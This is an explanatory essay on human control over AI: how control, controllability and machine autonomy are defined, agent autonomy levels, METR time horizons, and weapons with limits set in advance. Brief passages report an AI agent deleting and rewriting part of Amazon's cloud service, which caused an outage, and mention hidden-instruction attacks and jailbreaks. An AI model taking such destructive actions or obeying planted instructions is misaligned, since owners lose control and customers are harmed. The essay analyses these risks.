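# Human control over AI systems: machine autonomy, controllability and outside control over individuals

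## What do control, controllability and autonomy mean?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to decide what AI systems are for and to make them serve that purpose reliably. An AI system, broadly defined, is a machine that turns its inputs into predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. Examples include a program that scores loan applications and an agent that writes and runs its own code. The subject covers two worries. The first is that people may lose control of AI because a system does something its owners never wanted and they cannot stop it in time. The second is that companies, employers and governments may gain more control over individuals, because they can use AI systems, working exactly as intended, to steer what people believe, choose or are able to do.

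The worry about losing control of machines is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be sure of the purpose they put into it. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, quotes both. The worry about individuals coming under outside control draws on other cases. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, points to Cambridge Analytica's attempt to manipulate voters and to an experiment in which Facebook swayed users towards particular emotional states. In both cases the problem was how people used the technology, not that they had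 lost control of it.

The two are easy to confuse, since both use the word "control" and few writers define it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often do not say what control is, or exactly what people would lose.

### From a thermostat to a government

A thermostat is a simple example of control. Someone who wants an office at 20°C, give or take two degrees, sets the dial. The device measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. It then measures again, which picks up the effect of its last action. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines control as this same process of monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output,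 and correcting any mismatch.

That definition assumes that somebody has already chosen the expected output. This is harmless for a heating system but leaves out most of what matters for a government. A government that wants policies its voters like has no single measure to check, and it acts through officials, courts and firms that have their own aims. It can seldom control them as directly as a thermostat switches a boiler, so it passes laws, offers incentives and waits to see how people respond. Its goals also change, and agreeing on them is a large part of governing. A deadlocked parliament may have a full treasury and a loyal civil service and still be unable to act on the matter that divides it.

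Some social theorists conclude that "control" is the wrong word for such cases. Chin and colleagues discuss one version of this view, from Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. They recommend that people learn how the system operates and shape its conditions instead. The reply is that controlling people mostly consists of shaping conditions anyway. This seems right, and in practice we need the word to distinguish a government that can steer its economy, however roughly, from one that cannot.

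### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Under this definition, nobody controls a journey faster than light, because it is impossible, or the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A person who wins the lottery did not control the result either, because they could not reliably win again.

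In the formal version of the definition, *g* is a goal and *s* is a system, meaning anything the goal-setter uses to achieve the goal, such as a boiler, a workforce or a daily routine. The function *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. Someone is in control of goal *g* if they have at least one system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. A person can therefore be in control of one goal without being in control of another, even if one is a step towards the other.

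The weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition is that it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. An engineer may require a server to run 95% of the time, but an artist can't put a number on good work. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether anyone controls it. This is probably unavoidable in such a broad definition, but it means that a claim of control is incomplete until someone specifies how much reliability is enough.

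The framework has four requirements for being in control, and a delivery company with a fleet of trucks can illustrate all of them. The company has to be able to set goals and to reset them. If a storm closes the road, it must switch to rail, delay the parcels or cancel the job. If it can only repeat its original order, it has lost control of the delivery, even if every truck works.

Control also needs a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention like the thermostat's. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a bus operator that plans its routes from its timetable app's data will miss the elderly passengers who do not use the app, and will then cut their buses based on figures that look sound.

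Control also depends on variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for the range of responses available to a system. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however strong the heater is. Only the responses the system will actually use count. If the owner has capped the boiler to save fuel, its spare capacity doesn't keep the people in the office warm.

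The last requirement is that the goals of the parts be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, at least where the two interact. The company is unaffected if a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it matters a great deal if the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address and the driver scans the parcels and keeps them.

These requirements can conflict. A company that scripts a driver's every turn gets close alignment, but when a road is closed, the driver has no authority to take another. Complete control is therefore impossible for anyone who works through others, and often undesirable. A shepherd with a dog can get the flock into the right field without directing each sheep.

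### Who is in control, and at what level

If the driver steals the truck and everything in it, he is in control in the sense defined above, because he has set a goal and is reaching it. The company is not in control, at least of delivering those goods. Whether the truck is under control therefore depends on whose control is meant.

Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level of goal, from the day's operations up to long-term strategy. If a truck skids off the road, for example, the company has lost control of that truck but may still deliver the goods with another. If an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company also loses control over the higher-level goal of delivering the goods.

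Their other main claim is that, on the broader definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This departs further from common usage, since most writers on AI take "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. For example, generative tools make evidence easy to fabricate, but checking it still takes a lot of work, so a court may no longer be able to establish facts as fast as its cases require. The court would lose control because its range of responses no longer matched its environment, even though the tools had taken nothing over. Chin and colleagues also report that in December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Customers lost control of whatever they ran on that service, but the agent gained none. Losses of this kind could also affect many firms at once, because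 three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' paid access to large language models in 2025.

This breadth is worth having because it includes cases where a person loses control of something that matters to them while every machine involved still obeys its owner. But it also means that a broken thermostat and a sinking ship count as losses of control, and a regulator who fears that an AI system will escape supervision may feel that the topic has changed. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "loss of control" alone.

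### A controls B with respect to goal G

A claim about control is clearer when written out in full: *A controls B with respect to goal G*. This is true when A can set G, G is not certain to happen anyway, and A can reliably bring it about by steering B. A and B may each be a person, a group or an organisation, and B may also be a machine.

Chin and colleagues are wary of saying that someone controls something. They argue that this wording hides the setting of goals and presupposes a one-way relation that may not exist. Including the goal, G, in the sentence meets the first objection. The second has some merit, since drivers also bargain with their employer, but a second sentence can swap A and B to describe this. The sentence also needs B, because the worry about individuals is that they may end up in B's place.

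Suppose the delivery company brings in software that plans routes and sets pay by the number of parcels delivered. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use and sets its goals there. If the software follows the company's instructions, the company controls the software with respect to fast delivery. If the pay scheme also reliably gets drivers to skip their breaks, the company controls the drivers with respect to fast delivery too. Here, control over the software helps the company control the drivers, so better control over a machine does not protect the people it is used to control. However, one side can lose control without the other gaining it. If the software fails, for example, the company and the drivers may both lose control of the working day.

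Control in this sense comes in degrees and kinds. Nyholm separates direct control, such as turning a steering wheel, from indirect control, such as telling a chauffeur where to go. He calls control robust to the extent that it persists when circumstances change, as a skilled driver's does in bad weather. He also lists five aspects of control: whether the thing follows one's values or instructions, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, whether and how precisely one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Different people may have different aspects of control over the same system. An engineer may understand a system she never sees running, the operator (the person who supervises or uses it while it runs) may monitor it without understanding it, and a manager may be the only one who can switch it off. It is then an open question whether any of them controls the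 system. Theories of meaningful human control address the further question of whether the control is good enough to make someone morally responsible for the outcome.

Influence is one of three related ideas that are easy to mistake for control. A influences B whenever A affects what B does, whether or not the effect serves any goal of A's. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. Each seller influenced the other's price at every step, but neither controlled it with respect to the obvious goal of selling the book.

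Power is harder to define. Chin and colleagues say that control differs from power but do not define power. In its ordinary sense, power is the means and authority that someone holds over others, such as money, rank or force. An occupying army may have a great deal of power over a town and still fail to get the cooperation it wants. A junior clerk with almost no power may control which cases a committee hears this week by choosing which file goes on top of the pile. Power often makes control possible, but one has to show that it does so for the goal in question.

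Controllability is a property of B. It is a system's capacity to be steered, corrected or stopped, whether or not anyone is doing so. Under the ISO/IEC specification, a controllable system must be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The specification leaves open who the controller is. That is sensible in an engineering document, but it means that a system can be fully controllable while the wrong person controls it, as a stolen car is.

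*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses a broader definition of human controllability, which requires that people can direct, oversee, intervene in and override AI, and that operators have enough awareness of the situation and enough authority to do so. This is a reasonable design aim, but as a definition it blurs the difference between a system being easy to stop and people being in a position to stop it. In an example from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation has a working off switch and the authority to use it, but no acceptable way to run essential services once the system is shut down. On this account, control is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, and placing a person somewhere in the chain of decisions does not establish it.

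### Autonomy in machines and in people

Operational autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human direction or approval at each step. Whether a machine could be autonomous in a richer sense is a question for theories of machine autonomy.

Personal autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern their own life. Prunkl divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency requires that the person can act on those beliefs, values and motives, which means having real options and being able to choose among them.

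A person can lose either autonomy or agency and keep the other. For example, a man is trying to give up gambling. A betting app has data showing that he gives in when he cannot sleep, and sends him a free bet at two in the morning. He takes it, believing that he just felt like playing. His agency may be intact, since no option has been closed to him, but somebody else sought out and triggered the motive he acted on. In another case, a woman knows that she needs a medical treatment, but a program that ranks patients by need puts her too low on the list, and the clinic does not call her. Her wishes are entirely her own, but she lacks a way to act on them.

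Authenticity is the harder of the two to establish, because everyone's values come partly from other people. Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, for whom a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. If that is right, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether an app has manipulated its users. Someone has to ask them, after they have had time to reflect, whether they stand by what they did, and the gambler would probably say no.

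Authenticity also concerns where a person's goals come from, which the definition of control leaves out. A person who sets goals and reliably reaches them is in control in the sense of Chin and colleagues, even if another party planted those goals. Their framework covers some of these cases, because a planted goal often conflicts with the person's higher goals and so counts as misaligned. It works less well when manipulation has also changed the higher goals, or when someone with few options has learned to want only what is available. In both cases, the person may achieve all their goals without governing their own life.

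When B is a person and A reliably steers B's choices, beliefs or options for A's own goals, A has outside control over B. This overlaps with a loss of personal autonomy, but the two are different. If the clinic's program ranked the woman too low because of a coding error, she lost an option she needed, but no one was steering her. The chauffeur drives where his passenger tells him to, for the passenger's purposes, but if he took the job freely and can leave it, he may be as autonomous as anyone else.

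## In what sense are AI systems autonomous?

People call a machine autonomous for at least three reasons. It may work without step-by-step direction, which is operational autonomy. It may have learned how to behave from its own history. Or it may form its own aims and revise them. A machine can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. A lift runs all day without an attendant, but it has learned nothing. A spam filter learns from every message its owner marks as junk, but the owner still decides what it is for. Disputes about autonomous AI are often confused because one side means a machine that works without step-by-step direction and the other means one that forms its own aims.

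One way to relate these senses is to treat them all as forms of self-control. In *Autonomy*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler calls a thing autonomous if it controls its own behaviour, or some relevant part of it, even if it does not control everything that acts on it. A good footballer, for example, cannot control the wind but can use it to bend a free kick into the goal. On this view, autonomy comes in degrees, and the definition does not rule out machines.

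### Boden's three dimensions

Wheeler measures those degrees along three dimensions that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden set out in 1996. An agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its behaviour, the more it itself generates the mechanisms behind that behaviour, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

Experience matters to Boden because it makes agents into individuals. Two agents of the same make may respond differently to the same event if they have different pasts. An ordinary thermostat has no such individuality, since every unit of that model does the same thing at 19°C. A driverless car depends heavily on learning, but most of the learning happens at the company, which then installs the same software in every vehicle, so a car that has spent a year on the road usually drives like a new one. Much the same is true of a language-model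 agent, a program that uses a large language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its developer trains the model and then runs many identical copies. Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions, which can make two copies behave differently. But in Boden's terms, most of what an agent has learned is closer to an inborn trait than to individual experience.

Self-generation is about where a system's mechanisms come from. Wheeler's example is Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation of flocking birds, in which each bird followed three local rules: don't get too close to the others, don't get too far away, and move at about their speed. The birds formed a flock that held together as it went round obstacles, although Reynolds had written no rule for the flock as a whole. A designer has specified everything a thermostat does. A driverless car is usually a mixture, because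 engineers train the networks that recognise pedestrians but write many of the car's limits by hand. A language model scores higher than either, because nobody wrote the mechanisms by which it summarises a contract or finds a bug; they formed during training. A high score means little by itself, though, since, as Wheeler points out, slime moulds and some chemical reactions organise themselves too.

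People reflect when, for example, they notice that they lose their temper when hungry and decide to eat before meetings. A thermostat cannot reflect, and a driverless car can replan its route but does not reconsider how it trades speed against safety. Wheeler, writing before the current generation of language models, thought that older AI programs, which worked on explicit rules, provided the best models of reflection. That judgement is weaker now because language-model agents can examine and revise their own methods in words. An agent can read its plan, find that a step failed and rewrite the instructions it will follow next, so it can reflect much more than the car can. However, it usually cannot alter its trained network, and a change of method may last only as long as the notes that record it.

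The thermostat therefore has no autonomy on any of Boden's dimensions, even though it runs all winter without anyone directing it. Her dimensions describe where a machine's behaviour comes from, not how closely anyone supervises it.

### Ceded control and a life-plan

Wheeler thinks a machine could score high on all three dimensions without being what people fear most, a superintelligent machine that pursues its own goals at humanity's expense. Such a machine would also need to form its own life-plan and adapt it in light of experience and evidence. An agent that spent all its time improving other people's tax returns could still be excellent at learning, organising itself and reflecting.

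Explaining what would make a life-plan the machine's own is hard, because it seems to require a theory of the self, and perhaps of consciousness. Wheeler tries a simpler approach. Philosophers often define the self partly by a set of "pro-attitudes", the higher-order desires, values and beliefs that reflect what someone approves of. An autonomous agent can add to this set as it learns. Wheeler cites an argument by Niker, Reiner and Felsen that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which adjusts the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. AI researchers have used Bayesian methods for decades, so he concludes that machines could in principle become fully autonomous.

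This argument makes it plausible that a machine could revise its values by a method the brain may also use. But Wheeler also needs to show that the values are the machine's own, and a rule for revising values does not settle that. A company could write the machine's starting values and choose its evidence, and the machine would then update faultlessly towards whatever the company wanted. The same problem makes authenticity hard to establish in people.

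Wheeler considers a much milder form of autonomy more pressing, that of systems to which people cede control within some domain, such as cars, weapons and medical assistants. These systems can do serious harm without having goals of their own. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver on board killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her about six seconds before the impact and classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had given it no means of emergency braking because they feared false alarms would make the car drive erratically.

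Wheeler's deeper concern is that neural networks may categorize things differently from people. He describes an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on a network trained to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. They altered some of the car pictures by amounts too small for the eye to notice, and the network classed them as "not cars". Anyone who cedes control to such a system relies on its categories without knowing exactly what they are.

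Wheeler suggests that the demanding kind of autonomy might reduce the dangers of the mild kind. A machine that knew how its actions affected sentient beings, and could reflect on this, would be less likely to harm them unknowingly. He thinks the risk would fall further if the machine could also form its own life-plan and adjust it as it learned. He calls the idea speculative and adds that the plan would have to be based on understanding of and empathy for humankind.

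The part about reflection is plausible, but the part about a life-plan is much less so. A machine can weigh the consequences for people while serving its owner's goals, and giving it goals of its own would bring back the danger Wheeler began with. Reflection also relies on the categories the machine already has, so if a self-driving car misclassifies a pedestrian as a vehicle, its reflection will be based on that error.

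### Can a machine answer for what it does?

Another tradition ties autonomy to responsibility. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) argues that machines lack autonomy in the moral sense, however well they work on their own. She starts from the exchange in which people take responsibility for their conduct. When someone objects to what they did, they give reasons, which the other person accepts or disputes.

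Battaglia draws most of her argument from Robert Brandom and Stephen Darwall. For Brandom, to assert something is to make a commitment that others may challenge and the speaker must then defend. For Darwall, moral obligations arise from the demands that people are entitled to make of one another as equals. An autonomous agent is therefore someone who can recognise that others are owed reasons and can answer blame with a justification or remorse. Battaglia adds a requirement from the theory of moral responsibility, guidance control, which also underlies the best-known account of meaningful human control. She holds that AI systems meet none of these conditions, because they turn inputs into outputs without committing themselves to anything or recognising anyone. She concludes that people must make decisions about life and death, even if a machine could make them more accurately.

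The obvious objection is that language models now seem to exchange reasons routinely. A chatbot will justify an answer when asked, and it will often back down when a user points out a mistake. Battaglia regards such behaviour as simulated morality, but she makes the claim about AI in general and tests no current model. She also does not explain what a machine would have to do to count as taking part in an exchange of reasons.

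A better defence of Battaglia's view starts from what happens after the exchange. A builder who promises to mend a roof knows that if he breaks the promise, the customer can sue him and the neighbours can stop hiring him. A chatbot that apologises for bad advice may give the next user the same advice a minute later, and the company will have to pay any damages. This difference is a good reason to deny that today's systems take responsibility, but a weaker reason to accept her further claim that no machine ever could, because it depends on how people currently build and treat these systems.

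The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy as acting on a law one gives oneself. It argues that robots lack free will because programming and outside inputs determine what they do, and that people should therefore call them "independent" instead of "autonomous". But genes and upbringing may also determine what people do. Battaglia avoids this problem because she relies on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have prior causes. The Cape Town article accepts, however, that a conscious machine able to interpret moral norms and revise its own ethical framework would change the debate.

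Boden and Wheeler's graded view is less opposed to Battaglia's than it looks, because even an ability that exists only between people can grow by degrees. A child of six can give some reasons and accept some blame, and a child of sixteen can do far more. Parents start holding children to account well before the children can fully answer for themselves, partly to help them learn to do so. The two sides still disagree about whether a machine could ever start to acquire this ability, and neither has an argument that settles the question.

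The sense in which AI systems are autonomous matters for deciding who should make certain decisions and who should answer for any harm they cause. It matters much less for the fear of losing control, since a machine can pursue a goal its owners never wanted even if it isn't answerable to anyone.

### Levels of autonomy in practice

Engineers have mostly graded operational autonomy rather than address these questions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over when alerted.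 A level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could.

There is no such agreement about AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds three kinds of scale in use, based on how well the agent performs its tasks, on the agent's role or on the user's role. The labels are easy to mix up. At level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a "consultant" that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the user is the "consultant", and the agent leads the work and asks the user for advice.

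Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with one agent and one request, to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
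|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises papers on request | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs consent | Approves or refuses, and supplies passwords |
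| 5 | Observer | Plans, researches and writes the whole report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Only the arrangement changes from row to row, so the example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design choice and does not follow automatically from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a program that can only do sums has a great deal if it runs all day in the background unchecked. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The TrustX framework, which rates the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

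The scale is an imperfect measure of human involvement, because Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the user, and this may be another AI. A level 1 agent that takes all its orders from a second agent could therefore work with no person involved. A lower level is also not always safer. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent that can make money by itself once somebody clicks "approve" carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

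Another problem is that the test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels could confuse an agent's capability with its autonomy, which they set out to separate. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and place it at level 5 if it succeeded often enough. Otherwise they would add the help allowed at level 4, then level 3, and so on until it passed. But one agent may need help because it is bad at the work, and another because its developer made it wait for permission. The test could give both the same level.

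### What task length measures

The same confusion surrounds the most widely quoted measure of progress in AI agents, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

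*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. This does not mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

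The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

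The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single model's figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double a model's horizon or cut it by more than half. Faisal notes that the human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

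Models do less well on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

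All of this is evidence about capability. METR states on its page that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. More importantly, the tests do not vary how much people are involved. The agent works alone on each task, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that no task in its set involved going back and forth with a person. The results therefore show how often an agent succeeds when left alone, but not how closely anyone supervises it in use, or whether it would stop if told to. A deployer can make an agent with a very long horizon ask permission before every command.

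A long time horizon does not show that it is wise to leave an agent alone, though it makes doing so more tempting. METR pointed out in a January note that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, far above the 50% success rate that defines the horizon. It also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. A model that needs people to step in half as often will probably fail in more complex ways that take them longer to fix.

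## Does more autonomy in an AI system mean less human control?

Many engineers have assumed that autonomy and human control are two ends of one scale, so that giving a machine more autonomy means giving up some control. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation are such a scale. At level 1, the computer offers no help and the person does everything. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person. The SAE levels for cars follow the same pattern.

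The view that more autonomy means less human control is partly true by definition, since a machine with more operational autonomy needs less direction at each step. But directing each step is only one way to control a machine. Someone who takes a lift chooses a floor and leaves the rest to the machinery, yet reaches that floor more reliably than someone hauling on a rope.

### Two scales instead of one

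Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, therefore rates automation and human control separately, which allows four combinations.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Lift, camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman usually recommends designs in which a device does most of the work but people still control it. He makes exceptions for tasks that are too fast for people, such as opening an airbag in a crash, and for tasks that people enjoy doing themselves, such as playing the piano.

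Too much automation and too much human control can both be deadly. Boeing's 737 MAX had automatic flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and the pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. A car under its driver's complete control will start even if the driver is drunk, which is why some cars have a breath-test lock. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* calls the first failure over-automation and the second over-control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) concludes more generally that greater autonomy does not necessarily mean less human control.

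The lift shows that autonomy and human control can go together. But the scheme lacks a way to measure human control, and the chart can show only one party's control over a device, so the device's place on it depends on whose control is counted. During a crash, a driver has no control over the airbag, while the manufacturer, which chose how hard an impact must be to set it off, has a good deal of control over it when it comes to protecting the driver's head.

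Giving an AI system more autonomy can reduce one person's control over one goal. Suppose a supervisor has to approve every payment that a program makes, and the company changes the rule so that payments go through unless she objects within ten seconds. If nothing else changes, she has less control than before. But more autonomy does not always mean less control, because designers can change other things at the same time. For example, if they also cap the size of payments or make them reversible, she may have more control over what the company loses to bad payments.

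### Controlling something that controls itself

In *Elbow Room* (1984), which Wheeler summarises, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the broader point that we can sometimes control a thing that controls itself by arranging the outside factors it responds to. It keeps its basic claim to autonomy because its own mechanisms still produce the behaviour. A beekeeper who wants her bees to pollinate an orchard can put the hives among the trees without directing any individual bee. Similarly, a company can steer a coding agent by choosing which files it can read and which tests its code must pass, while the agent works out every edit.

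Controlling a system through outside factors works only if the controller can predict how it will respond. A beekeeper, for example, relies on bees foraging near the hive. A machine that scores high on Boden's dimensions of autonomy, because its own history has shaped it and it can revise its methods, may respond differently next month. This kind of autonomy can reduce human control even if the amount of supervision stays the same. Anyone else who can change the outside factors can also use this method. For example, an attacker who hides an instruction in a file that an AI agent reads may steer the agent as effectively as its owner does.

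Di Nucci (2020) asks in *The Control Paradox* why people hand tasks over to technology. They often introduce a technology to gain control over a task, and then fear that it will take control away from them. This seems much less paradoxical once control over the task is distinguished from control over its result. A bank uses software to detect card fraud, for example, because no staff could check millions of payments a day. It gives up judging individual payments to get better control of its total losses.

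The Living Library describes how Di Nucci extends the idea to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to get better government, then feel they have lost control, which may be one motive for populism. Voters cannot follow every decision a government makes, but they can remove it at the next election. A bank that could neither review nor replace its fraud software would be much worse off, which suggests that it would have delegated too much.

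### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that people can control even autonomous weapons that nobody can recall after launch, by setting limits beforehand that rule out some outcomes. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still in the field. The commander can also limit its range, have it deactivate itself after an hour, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires.

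Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood holds that people need to be in the policy loop but not always in the firing loop. A system is "will-extending" if people who understand it use it to carry out what they have already decided, and "will-offloading" if they let it decide for them.

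A program that recommends targets to officers can be will-offloading even though it cannot fire anything, because the officers may come to approve whatever it suggests. How often live supervision fails in this way is an empirical question. But if it does fail, the weapon that no one can recall is under firmer human control than the program that only gives advice, which is the opposite of what the one-scale view implies.

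Wood's argument holds only if the people deploying the weapon act in good faith and know its limitations, and the weapon does not go on learning in the field. He states most of these conditions. His standard for meaningful control may also be too low. He maintains that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun but is using it with gross negligence. That may be true of the gun, but the shooter does not control where the bullets land, which determines who gets hurt. Wood does separate control over a tool from control over outcomes, but the limits he recommends are valuable because they narrow the outcomes, so it is hard to see why control over the tool alone should be enough.

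Limits set in advance also cover only what somebody foresaw. If refugees cross the field on tractors that night, a time limit would not stop the attack, but a supervisor watching a screen could. The risk is small when the weapon operates for one hour over a few square miles, but a general-purpose agent with web access meets a far greater range of situations. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue similarly in *Controllable AI* that what counts as safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training procedure can list all of these beforehand. They conclude that something must also correct the system while it runs, though it need not be a person.

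### What the inputs can reach

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, a system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second in finite time. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment. Controllability in this sense requires more than being able to steer, correct or stop a system, because every state must be reachable.

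A flat with two rooms can illustrate the definition. The front room has a unit that can heat or cool, the back room has nothing, and the door between them is shut. Let *x* and *y* be the temperatures of the front and back rooms, in degrees above the temperature outdoors, and let *u* be the heating or cooling that the unit supplies in an hour. If each room loses a tenth of its warmth every hour, then

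next *x* = 0.9*x* + *u*

next *y* = 0.9*y*

If the back room starts at 10 degrees, it will be at 9 after an hour and 8.1 after two, whatever anyone does with the unit. No input will bring it to 15, so the system is not controllable, although the front room on its own can reach any temperature within an hour.

Opening the door lets warmth pass between the rooms:

next *x* = 0.8*x* + 0.1*y* + *u*

next *y* = 0.1*x* + 0.8*y*

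Now the system is controllable. Suppose both rooms start at 0 and the occupant wants both at 10 in two hours. In the first hour she sets *u* to 100, which brings the front room to 100 and leaves the back room at 0. In the second hour, the back room gains a tenth of 100 and reaches 10. The front room would otherwise fall only to 80, so she sets *u* to −70 to bring it to 10 as well. This meets the definition even though the front room would have been unbearable on the way, because the definition ignores how large the inputs are and everything that happens before the target is reached.

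It also doesn't account for what the occupant knows. To choose 100, she had to know that a tenth of the front room's warmth reaches the back room each hour. If she had thought it was a fifth, she would have chosen 50, and the back room would have reached only 5. A system can be formally controllable, meaning that a right input exists, even if nobody knows that input or can work it out in time.

Controllability also does not depend on how much a system does by itself. The temperatures in the flat change on their own whether the door is open or shut, but only the door determines whether the occupant can control both temperatures. A right input may exist without anyone knowing it, and this matters a great deal for AI. Some prompt may get a language model to do a job perfectly, but the model's owner may never find it. Meanwhile, an attacker may find a jailbreak, an input that gets round the model's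 safeguards and takes the model to a state that its developer wanted nobody to be able to reach. Developers do not want their models to be fully controllable in the formal sense, because every harmful state would then be reachable too.

### How many responses a controller needs

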